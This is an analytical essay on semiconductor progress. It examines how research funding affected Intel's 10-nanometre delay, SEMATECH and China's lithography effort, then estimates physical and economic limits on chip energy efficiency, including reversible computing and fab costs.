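Intel planned to sell chips made with its 10-nanometre process by about 2016. (The names of such processes no longer measure any part of the transistor.) In 2015 the company moved the date to the second half of 2017. In 2018 it shipped a small number of laptop processors with their graphics circuits switched off. It shipped laptop chips in volume in 2019 and server chips in 2021.

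Intel was not short of money. Its accounts show research spending of $12 billion to $14 billion a year from 2015 to 2019, about $65 billion in total. Much of that went to designing chips rather than learning how to make them, so the total overstates spending on the manufacturing process. Still, TSMC spent less than $3 billion on research in 2018, the year it began volume production with a process of similar density.

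Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, told investors in 2018 that the company had set itself too hard a target by trying to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in a single step. EUV wasn't ready, so Intel had to print some layers in four, five or six exposures, and each extra exposure added a chance of misaligning the pattern. By ASML's own estimate, which VerWey cites, a 7-nanometre chip needs 34 lithography steps with DUV but nine with EUV.

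Finding the cause of low yields (too few working chips per wafer) takes several rounds of testing. Engineers change the recipe, send wafers through a factory for two or three months, measure the results and try again. A richer company can test more changes in each round, but it can't start the next round before the wafers come out. So Intel could spend more than any other company in the industry and still complete only a handful of rounds a year.

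TSMC's success with DUV machines suggests that Intel's main problem was its choice of target rather than a general limit on what research money can do. Even so, a very large budget did not let Intel recover quickly from a bad decision. With a smaller budget, it might have been even later.

### SEMATECH and the two-year cycle

SEMATECH is the usual example of money speeding up chip research. Fourteen American chip companies formed the consortium in 1987 to catch up with Japan. The US government contributed about $100 million a year until 1996, and the members roughly matched it. In the early 1990s SEMATECH aimed to cut the time between generations of chip technology from three years to two, and the industry kept to the shorter cycle from the middle of the decade. The industry analyst Dan Hutcheson told MIT Technology Review in 2011 that each new generation used to need 30 per cent more research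 money than the one before, but that the increase fell to 12.5 per cent soon after SEMATECH began.

The timing fits, but other things were happening at the same time, including competition, which Moore gave as the reason for the shorter cycle. Companies outside SEMATECH sped up too, which could mean that the consortium contributed little to the speedup, or that its work on manufacturing equipment reached everybody through the equipment's suppliers.

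Irwin and Klenow's *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996) estimated that SEMATECH membership led companies to cut their total research spending by around $300 million a year. One explanation is that the members stopped repeating each other's experiments and got more research out of each dollar. If so, and if SEMATECH did shorten the cycle, it did so through coordination, since total spending fell. It would also mean that much of the public money replaced private money.

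Coordinating research also carries risks. VerWey notes that in 1997 a SEMATECH task force ranked EUV fourth among possible successors to DUV, behind methods based on X-rays, electrons and ions. If the whole industry had spent its research money on the three methods ranked above it, the EUV machines that chipmakers now depend on might have come later or not at all. Intel and the national laboratories kept work on EUV going, which looked like duplication at the time.

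### China under export controls

China's effort is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a state can speed up chip research by spending more, though other governments are trying to block it. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept ASML from selling any EUV machine to China since 2019, and later rules also restrict the more advanced DUV machines.

China's effort is older than these controls. Its lithography company SMEE was founded in 2002 with state backing, built a prototype 90-nanometre machine in 2011, and has sold almost none since. Funding has grown considerably, and the third phase of the national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, aims to invest $48 billion, with lithography among its stated targets, according to the AI Futures Project.

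China has made visible progress in the past two years. In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines, which sharpen the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Machines of this type can print 28-nanometre features in one exposure and reach 7 nanometres with several, though with lower yields (TrendForce, 2026). The Standard's *Inclusive governance takes center stage* gives figures of five machines for 2026 and about 20 for 2027, far below the 130 a year that James (2026) gives for ASML in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

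A secret government project in Shenzhen finished an EUV prototype in early 2025. By September 2026 it could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip, according to TrendForce. In October a start-up called Landau Flint showed an EUV light source at a trade fair in Shanghai. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), a Russian report on the fair, puts the output of the company's smaller model at a little over 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds. It puts series production three to five years away.

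China makes its best chips with foreign machines. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the country's 7-nanometre chips to DUV machines that it stockpiled from ASML before the restrictions. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. The tightest limit on Huawei this year is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data, which Chinese firms have only begun to make in quantity.

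The shortage shows in the size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of about 3 to 12 per cent. Cottier and Bye worked out the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were inside. One or two other Chinese sites may be slightly bigger.

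Horinger has land, buildings and plenty of electricity, but it needs more and better chips. The 7 per cent figure measures chips in use, though, so it reflects the bans on buying foreign chips as well as the pace of Chinese research.

### What is missing besides money?

Experienced people are among the things chip research needs most. Seven chip-industry experts surveyed in 2021 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, rated skilled staff about as important to China's equipment makers as investment, blueprints and inspection machines combined. The sample is tiny, but insiders also told Reuters that the Shenzhen project's prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees.

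China's suppliers also lag behind. ASML reportedly makes only about 15 per cent of an EUV machine and buys the rest from some 5,000 firms. Several of these, such as Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers, led the world in their fields before EUV existed. Many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of university projects. Chinese firms have less than 1 per cent of the market for the light-sensitive coatings that DUV machines need, and they have barely started on coatings for EUV.

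Chinese toolmakers have also lacked demanding customers. A chip factory that could buy from ASML had no reason to risk its wafers on a worse machine. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its factory. Without that use, SMEE could not find out what was wrong with its machines, and two decades of state subsidies alone did not change this. Export controls may now be giving Chinese toolmakers that practice, because SMIC can no longer buy the best DUV machines abroad and has been testing a DUV machine from the Chinese firm Yuliangsheng since September 2025.

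### Is China only late?

The opposing view is that all of these gaps will close with time and the controls only postpone the date. Even CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which favours the controls, accepts that they can at best slow China down. There are good reasons to expect China to be quicker than ASML was. Its engineers know that EUV works and which approaches failed, such as the xenon light source that ASML tried before it settled on tin. They can take apart old ASML machines, buy second-hand parts, and use AI systems to help with software and simulation. Chinese makers of etching and cleaning equipment have already won a lot of business at home.

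The AI Futures Project treats the Shenzhen prototype as comparable to the machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* repeats the Chinese target dates that Reuters reported.

| Milestone | ASML and its customers | China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV prototype | 2006 | early 2025 |
| First chips from a prototype | 2008 (test chips) | 2028 (official target), 2030 (insiders) |
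| First pre-production machine at a chipmaker | 2010 | not yet |
| 5-nanometre chips in commercial production | 2020 | 2037–2039 (AI Futures Project) |

ASML took nine years from the start of its programme to build a prototype. China took four years if its serious effort began in 2021, when Huawei took a central role, or ten if it began with the government's 2015 industrial plan. Counting from 2021, China's head start saved about five years, although its machine contains ASML parts. There is no sign yet of a saving in the next step, producing chips. ASML's prototypes produced test chips within two years, while even China's official target allows three years to produce a "working chip", which may be a stricter standard.

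The AI Futures Project took China's prototype date and added the 12 to 14 years that ASML and TSMC needed to get the dates in the last row. These dates assume ASML's pace after the prototype, so they can't show whether more money would shorten the research. The project offers them as a starting point and discusses reasons they could be earlier or later. If China prints 5-nanometre chips with its own EUV machines in the early 2030s, that would be strong evidence that a determined state can shorten the work. Working chips in 2028 would be much weaker evidence, because ASML's customers had test chips in 2008 and still waited eleven years for a product.

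A delay may well not change what computing eventually achieves, but a machine that arrives in 2037 makes no difference to a forecast that runs to 2030.

### Reading the cases together

Bigger budgets didn't reliably make research faster. ASML's 17 years of EUV research cost roughly half of what Intel spent on research in one year of its 10-nanometre delay. Money seems to have mattered most where it kept research going on an unpopular approach, as at the American laboratories in the 1990s, or guaranteed a buyer for a machine that didn't work yet. It helped least when everyone was waiting for the same experiment. Forecasters therefore have more reason to think that extra funding makes an advance more likely than that it makes the advance come sooner.

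Four well-known cases can't establish a general rule about whether money speeds up chip research. EUV and Intel's 10-nanometre process are famous because they were late, and a project that extra money brought in on time would not have become a case study. Delays are also measured against predicted schedules, so part of every delay is a forecasting error. China's effort has had to deal with sanctions as well as technical problems. Hard problems also attract big budgets, which makes money look less useful than it is.

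A fair test would compare similar projects whose budgets differed for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. The Department of Energy's withdrawal from EUV nearly provided such a test, because it was part of wider budget cuts. But Intel stepped in to keep the researchers together, so nobody found out how much longer the work would have taken with less money.

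## How much room do physical limits leave?

China may catch up with ASML given enough time, but other limits on computing don't change with time. A few apply to any computer, while others apply only to today's silicon chips. A different technology could avoid the limits specific to silicon, and funding can at least pay for the search for one.

Most of these limits are about energy. A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so the energy per FLOP determines how much computation a given power supply and cooling system can support. A limit on efficiency caps the computation anyone can get from each unit of electricity, however much they pay for the chip. It doesn't cap total compute, because a buyer with more electricity can run more chips.

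### The heat of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat for every bit of information it erases. Almost all computers erase information constantly. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of adding 2 and 2. The computer keeps the answer, 4, but loses the record of whether it added 2 and 2 or 1 and 3.

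To see where the minimum comes from, picture a bit as a box that holds a single gas molecule. If the molecule is in the left half, the bit is 0, and if it is in the right half, the bit is 1. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. One way is to remove the partition between the halves and push in a piston from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. A single molecule in a volume v exerts a pressure of kT/v, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At a constant temperature, halving the volume from V to V/2 takes work of

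W = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2

The molecule has the same energy afterwards as before, so all of this work leaves the box as heat.

Any mechanism that erases a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, known as Landauer's bound. Erasure reduces the bit's possible states from two to one, so its entropy (a measure of disorder) falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy. At temperature T, they must therefore absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, the bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

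An H100 doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 700 watts uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP, which is 240 million times the bound. This ratio overstates how much more efficient chips can become, because it compares a whole FLOP with a single bit. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers to get one 16-bit answer loses at least 16 bits, and an ordinary circuit loses many more in the intermediate steps. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes ten erasures for an operation on 8-bit numbers. On that assumption, chips could become about three million times as efficient as they were in 2025.

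Even three million is too high. A circuit that stored each bit with only the minimum energy would make constant errors, because random thermal motion would keep flipping the bits. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. The chip also needs energy to move its results along wires, which Landauer's bound doesn't include.

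Cooling a computer lowers the bound, which is proportional to temperature, but it doesn't lower the minimum total energy, because removing the heat takes work. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, describes a superconducting memory bit that flips using about five times the minimum energy, with a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. It works at −269°C, about four degrees above absolute zero, where Landauer's bound is some 70 times lower than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator would need about 70 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, which at the bound exactly cancels the saving. Real refrigerators need much more, so cold chips can beat ordinary ones only because ordinary ones are still so far above the bound.

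### The speed of light and the quantum speed limit

The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a computer can exchange results. In one clock cycle of an H100, light travels 16 centimetres, and signals in wires are slower. Parts that are further apart can work independently for a while, as the chips in a large training run do, but a calculation whose steps depend on one another runs slowly unless the parts doing it are close together.

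Quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can change. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest level needs at least h/4E seconds to reach a completely distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). A computer with that energy can therefore perform at most 4E/h steps a second (*Spacetime foam*, 2008).

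Computers are far from reaching this limit. To switch in about 100 picoseconds, a transistor must contain at least 1.7 × 10⁻²⁴ joules, some 1,700 times less than Landauer's bound. It need not lose this energy as heat. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd used the limit to calculate that a one-kilogram computer that converted its whole mass into energy for computing could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ steps a second. No budget in any forecast comes near that number, so the limits of silicon matter much more.

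### Why smaller transistors stopped running cooler

Until about 2005, chipmakers could make transistors smaller and faster without making chips hotter. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had explained why in 1974, and engineers call the rule Dennard scaling.

Switching a transistor means charging a capacitor, which takes energy proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. Suppose engineers reduce the voltage and every dimension of the transistor by 30 per cent. C and V both fall to 0.7 of their old values, so the energy per switch falls to 0.7³, or about a third. The transistor also switches 1.4 times as fast, so its power falls to about half. It takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip. The new chip gives off the same heat as the old one while doing nearly three times as much work.

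The voltage then stopped falling. If it stays constant, the same shrinkage cuts the energy per switch only to 0.7 times its previous value, and a chip with twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast gives off twice as much heat. Moore warned engineers in 2003 that "no exponential is forever", and IET's *Is AI the over-hyped bubble that is about to burst?* notes that the power savings from shrinking ran out within a year. Clock speeds have stayed at a few gigahertz since. According to figures that Ho and colleagues cite, operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, but have doubled only every 2.7 years since.

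Leakage limits how far engineers can lower the voltage. A transistor that is off still lets a little current through. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor of the ordinary kind needs 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, so lowering its turn-on voltage by 60 millivolts makes it leak ten times as much when it is off. Better manufacturing cannot reduce the 60 millivolts, because they come from the same thermal energy, kT, as Landauer's bound.

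Better manufacturing reduced leakage in other ways. Leakage power grew from about 0.01 per cent of switching power in 1990s chips to roughly 10 per cent a few generations later, and an industry roadmap from the early 2000s predicted that it would soon exceed switching power. Chipmakers then adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose gate (the part that turns the current on and off) surrounds a raised fin on three sides. Ho and colleagues show that a chip with as many transistors as the H100 would waste 520 watts while idle with the leakage of an older type of transistor, but only about a hundredth of a watt with the FinFET leakage reported in one study.

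The energy used by wires has been harder to reduce. Charging a millimetre of wire takes an amount of energy that depends mainly on the wire's capacitance, which hardly changes as the wire gets thinner. Ho and colleagues found that capacitance per unit length had stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in every industry roadmap from 2007 to 2022, and the 2022 edition projected no improvement for another 15 years. By their figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it. AI chips reuse each number many times so that they fetch less often, but moving data still uses most of the energy in AI, according to Live Science's *MIT's chip stacking breakthrough could cut energy use in power-hungry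 AI processes*.

A chip would need fewer trips to the main memory if more data fitted on the processor itself, but the memory cells there have almost stopped shrinking. According to Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*, a German report on a TSMC workshop in November 2026, TSMC fitted 6 per cent more memory into the same area when it moved from its 5-nanometre process to its 3-nanometre one, and another 11 per cent with its 2-nanometre process, which entered production in late 2025. Together, these gains come to 18 per cent in about five years, while Moore's law would have brought more than a fivefold increase. TSMC promises a 28 per cent gain for its next full generation in 2028, so the stall may be partly over.

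### How efficient can silicon get?

Ho and colleagues combined these costs into an estimate of the maximum efficiency of CMOS, the standard technology for silicon chips. They left out reversible, optical and analogue computing. For operations on 4-bit numbers, their formula is

energy per FLOP = Q N + c L N V²

The first term is the energy used to switch transistors, where Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches per FLOP. The second is the energy used to charge wires, assuming one wire per switch, with length L, capacitance per unit length c and voltage V.

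They gave each quantity a range. Q runs from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's bound. N runs from 30 to 3,000. The low end comes from a bare 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at each step, and the high end allows for control circuits. L runs from 12.5 to 190 nanometres, depending on how far transistors can shrink. They then drew thousands of random combinations from these ranges.

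The resulting ceiling was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit FLOP per joule. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers digit by digit takes 16 times as many steps as multiplying two 4-bit numbers, so Ho and colleagues divided by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit FLOP per joule. The H100 achieves 1.4 × 10¹², so the ceiling is about 207 times higher.

Their inputs also show how a gap of 240 million shrinks to about 200. The table uses the logarithmic midpoint of each range, except for the bare multiplier, where it uses the lowest number of switches.

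| What one 16-bit FLOP must pay for | Joules per FLOP | Possible gain over an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| One erased bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 240 million |
| Sixteen erased bits | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 15 million |
| 480 switches in a bare multiplier, each at Landauer's bound | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 510,000 |
| The same switches with enough energy to be reliable | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8,400 |
| 4,800 switches, to allow for control circuits | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 840 |
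| The full estimate, with wires | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 207 |

The wires account for only part of the last step. The step is also larger because the simulation includes many combinations in which one of the two terms is high and makes up most of the total.

The arithmetic behind the 207 is right, but the paper's printed range for wires alone, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, was mistakenly calculated without squaring the voltage. Squaring it makes the upper end ten times higher. The final estimate is too high to have come from the formula without the square, so the simulation probably used the right one.

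The assumptions affect the estimate more than the slip does. If energy rose only in proportion to the number of bits, as it does for moving data, the ceiling would be about 800 times the H100's efficiency. Voltage also matters a great deal, because wire energy depends on its square. Lowering it from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2, which some circuit studies found to be the best value, would cut wire energy twelvefold. Lowering it only to 0.5 volts, which other engineers consider the practical minimum, would halve wire energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that there is room for a 50-fold to 1,000-fold improvement, with an even chance that progress stops before 200-fold.

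If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, a 200-fold gain takes ln 200 / ln 1.4, or about 16 years. The H100 came out in 2022, so chips would reach the ceiling around 2038. If that trend has held for the four years since 2022, efficiency has already risen by a factor of 1.4⁴, or about 3.8, which leaves a factor of about 52 and 12 more years.

The growth rate comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still used it in 2026. The best chip in the 2024 data, Meta's MTIA, was 1.5 times as efficient as the H100 two years after it, a little behind the trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives a slower rate, doubling every three years. The table shows how much the time left depends on which rate is used.

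| Ceiling, compared with an H100 | Gain left in late 2026, at 1.4× a year | Years left | Gain left, if doubling takes 3 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 13-fold | 8 | 20-fold | 13 |
| 200 times | 52-fold | 12 | 79-fold | 19 |
| 1,000 times | 260-fold | 17 | 400-fold | 26 |

These dates are based on efficiency growing at full speed until it reaches the physical limit. Improvements will probably get harder as efficiency nears that limit, so the slowdown will start earlier and last longer.

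The ceiling also limits how cheap computation can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000 at industrial prices. Even if chips at the ceiling were free, a dollar spent on electricity would buy only about 2,200 times as much computation as a dollar spent on an H100 and its power. Beyond that point, research on silicon would no longer lower the price, and only cheaper electricity would.

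The ceiling leaves a great deal of room for growth in total compute. Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at the ceiling, using as much energy as the world consumed in 2021, could perform about 10³⁵ FLOP in a year. That is roughly ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

### What the industry promises

Chipmakers' plans for the next few years fall short of a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency each year. TSMC's next full generation, A14, is due in volume production in the second half of 2028. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026) reports that it should use 23 per cent less power at the same speed than N2P, a version of the 2-nanometre process, which means about 30 per cent more work per joule. TSMC also advertises a 50 per cent gain, but that figure is for A14 chips that use the newest circuit designs, compared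 with N2P chips that lack comparable ones. A13 will follow in 2029 and reduce chip area by 6 per cent, according to TSMC (2026).

Hardwareluxx reports that TSMC expects the logic circuits in high-performance chips to become 2.3 times as efficient between its N3P manufacturing process, which entered production in 2024, and its A12 process, due in 2029. That is about 18 per cent a year, including some gains from better circuit design. To stay on the 40 per cent trend, chip designers would have to find a similar gain each year from other sources, such as chip layout, memory and number formats. They have managed this so far, but if they stop, efficiency growth will slow long before efficiency reaches its physical limit.

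After A12, TSMC seems to be moving directly to transistors stacked in pairs. *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露！* (大原, 2026), a Japanese column on the company's plans, reports that TSMC has already shown a working memory cell of this kind. IBM announced its own stacked design in June 2026. According to *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026), it fits nearly 100 billion transistors on a fingernail-sized chip, almost twice the density of IBM's 2021 test chip, and is up to 70 per cent more efficient. IBM thinks it could reach the market within five years. The design shows that density can still nearly double, though this took IBM five years instead of two.

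Stacking is also a reason roadmaps are poor guides to the final limit. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected that the spacing between transistor gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, but placing transistors on top of each other can increase density without reducing that spacing.

Past predictions that computing would reach physical limits have a mixed record. In 2003 Moore was right that one particular trend would end, and the physical reason still holds. Leakage forecasts from the same period were wrong because they extended a trend for one type of transistor, and the industry switched to another. Michael Frank, a leading advocate of reversible computing, told a physics laboratory in 2021 that conventional computing was "approaching hard limits" (Frank 2021, *Reversible Computing*, slides). AI chips have become several times as efficient since then. Epoch AI's *Predicting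 GPU Performance* predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reached 0.7 nanometres, only a little more than the repeating unit of a silicon crystal. This kind of prediction is safer because it depends on the size of atoms and not on what engineers currently know how to make.

### Stacked chips and shorter numbers

Stacking memory directly on logic shortens the wires between them, which cuts the largest use of energy in AI. This is difficult because engineers have to build the upper layer at a temperature low enough not to damage the layer below. Live Science describes an experimental MIT device that combines a transistor and a memory element in this way. TSMC plans to offer on-chip memory stacked on A14 logic from 2029. These problems look solvable with research money and new factories.

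Heat sets a stricter bound on stacking. An H100 gives off up to 700 watts from a chip of about 8 square centimetres, and a second layer of active logic would roughly double the heat per unit of area. Memory runs cooler, so it is easier to stack. Stacking mainly helps real chips get closer to the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated. It would do little to raise that ceiling, because they counted only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and left out data transfers to and from memory.

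Lower precision means calculating with shorter numbers. Under the rule Ho and colleagues use, going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the energy per operation by a factor of 16, and some researchers have trained neural networks with 4-bit numbers. Shorter numbers have already sped up AI chips considerably. Epoch AI finds that the chips' raw speed rose by only about 20 per cent a year, with further gains from number formats and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

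Shortening the numbers needs relatively little research money, but it reaches its limit soonest. A number needs at least one bit, so after going from 16 bits to 4, designers can halve the length only twice more. A shorter number also holds less information, so a thousand 4-bit operations may do less useful work than a thousand 16-bit ones. If past efficiency gains came partly from shorter numbers, the trend behind the estimate of 12 more years includes gains that cannot continue for that long.

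A more radical idea is to compute with random noise instead of suppressing it. Researchers at MIT and the start-up Extropic have designed a "thermodynamic" computer that uses heat fluctuations to produce probable answers, which suits some AI tasks. IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) reports that the design could be up to 10,000 times as efficient on such tasks. That figure comes from simulations, and a commercial chip seems years away.

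### Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound applies only to erased information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle go below it. Landauer thought this was a dead end, because the machine would soon fill its memory with records of old steps. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a solution. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the working memory to its original state without erasing it. This takes twice as long as an ordinary calculation. In 1989 Bennett showed how to save much of the extra time by using slightly more memory.

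Reversible logic saves little unless the circuits also stop wasting energy when they switch. An ordinary chip connects a wire straight to the full supply voltage, and all the energy that the wire takes from the supply, CV², ends up as heat. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually instead. If it takes a time t, the current is CV/t, and the heat produced in a resistance R is

(CV/t)² × R × t = CV² × (RC/t)

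In a circuit designed to recover its energy, doubling the switching time t halves the heat. A circuit that switches slowly enough can return most of the energy to the power supply and use it again. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing such circuits, describes the trade between speed and energy as roughly one for one. AI suits these circuits because many chips can share the work, so an operator could run twice as many chips at half the speed and do the same work with half the energy.

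Reversible operations have no known minimum energy, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), but circuits that perform them with ordinary transistors still lose energy to leakage. A slower circuit leaks for longer during each step, so below some speed, slowing it further increases the energy it uses. Hanninen, Snider and Lent (2014) estimated that adiabatic switching could use about 10 times less energy than normal switching under a pessimistic model of an older transistor, and up to 10,000 times less with transistors that hardly leak. Savings in real circuits have been smaller. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) cites a tenfold saving in simulations and about a fivefold saving in measurements. *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (2020) predicts that achieving the full benefit will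 require new kinds of device.

About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips, many of which worked, but none became complex enough to sell. The most advanced recent attempt is Ice River, a chip from Vaire Computing, the London start-up that Frank joined. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank says it is the first to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the same chip.

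A 30 per cent saving equals a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency, or one year of the ordinary trend. Vaire had predicted 50 per cent, but for the power-recycling component alone. The chip's logic was simple, and Clarke reports in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that Vaire made the chip with a 22-nanometre process, which is many generations old. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the chip's speed as 500 megahertz, about a quarter of an H100's. Vaire hopes to have a competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, according to FirstPrinciples, though t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) notes that the company still needs to build more demonstration chips.

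Shortage of money has clearly held this research back. Frank told Quanta Magazine that grant reviewers used to say industry should fund the work, while people in industry had no idea what he was talking about. Ordinary chips were improving so fast that nobody needed an alternative. Support largely disappeared in the 2000s, and Frank left the field for a while. Vaire announced a $4.5 million funding round in 2024, whereas Intel spent $12 billion or more on research in each year of its 10-nanometre delay. More money might well bring a usable reversible chip sooner, since the field has tried so little.

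Customers would also need a reason to buy a reversible chip. Suppose it matches an H100 in price and in power use at full speed, so the chip costs $30,000 and five years of electricity costs $3,000. At half speed, a customer would need two chips to do the same work, spending $30,000 more on chips to save $1,500 on electricity. In this simple model, slowing down saves money only when the electricity for running at full speed costs more than the chip. If the chip cost $750, half speed would be the cheapest option. Reversible computing will become more attractive as chips get cheaper, or wherever a data centre cannot get more power at a reasonable price.

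## Who pays for better chips, and how long can spending grow?

Chip sales fund most chip research, though start-ups such as Vaire raise money from investors. In the long run, the research budget therefore depends on how many chips customers buy, and customers buy more when research has made the chips better.

### How sales and research feed each other

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) describes a loop between sales and improvement. The first buyers of a new product pay for research that improves it. The better product attracts more buyers, whose purchases fund the next improvement. For most products the loop soon winds down, because improvement gets too hard or the market stops growing. For general-purpose processors it ran for decades, as the market grew from a few military and space projects to more than two billion PCs. Intel alone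 spent $183 billion on research and new factories in about ten years.

If chips improve more slowly, customers keep their old ones for longer, so chip companies earn less and have less to spend on research, which can slow improvement further. Thompson and Spanuth found signs of this. General-purpose processors improved by 48 per cent a year at their peak, or about fiftyfold per decade, but by only 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013, or about twofold per decade. Krzanich said in 2016 that people were replacing their PCs every five or six years instead of every four. Americans kept their smartphones for 23 months on average in 2014 and 31 months in 2018.

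Slower progress in general-purpose chips also makes specialised chips more attractive. Specialised chips do fewer kinds of calculation, but much faster. They are expensive to design, and a customer who waits can buy a better general-purpose chip instead. When general-purpose chips improved by 48 per cent a year, a specialised chip that was 100 times as fast was worth designing only if customers needed about 83,000 of them. At 8 per cent a year, 15,000 were enough. Thompson and Spanuth expected customers to scatter among many small markets for specialised chips, leaving less money to improve general-purpose ones.

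Customers did move to specialised chips, but the market for one kind, AI chips, turned out to be enormous. These chips come from the same advanced factories as the best general-purpose processors, so their buyers now help pay for those factories.

### Rock's law

Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, is the claim that the cost of a chip factory, or fab, doubles about every four years, which is 19 per cent a year. If chip sales grow more slowly than that, each new fab takes a bigger share of the industry's revenue, until nobody can afford the next one.

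By the mid-1990s, Moore was worried about whether chip sales could keep up with the cost of making better chips. A typical piece of factory equipment cost Intel $12,000 in 1968, and Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. Fabs then under construction cost more than $2 billion. He calculated that if chip sales kept growing at their old rate, they would rise from about 0.1 per cent of world output in 1986 to 1 per cent by about 2005 and 10 per cent by about 2025. Moore said anything much over 1 per cent would surprise him. He therefore expected sales growth to slow while costs kept rising, and concluded that "financial realities" would control the pace of progress. He may have been unsure, since he told Gibbs two years later that he saw no shortage of capital.

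Moore was right about sales, at least until the AI boom. APNIC's *Chipping away at Moore's Law* (2023) cites an estimate that worldwide chip revenue was $602 billion in 2022, about 0.6 per cent of world output.

Rock's law has been less accurate. If the cost of a fab had doubled every four years from $2 billion in 1995, it would be about $430 billion in 2026, or more than two thirds of all chip revenue in 2022. In 2025 TSMC put the cost of its plans for Arizona at $165 billion for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. Even if all of that went on the fabs, they would cost less than $28 billion each. Thompson and Spanuth put the growth in fab costs at 11 per cent a year over 25 years, or 13 per cent including the cost of developing the manufacturing process, which means costs double about every six years rather than every four. All of these rates are rough, because fabs differ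 a lot in size.

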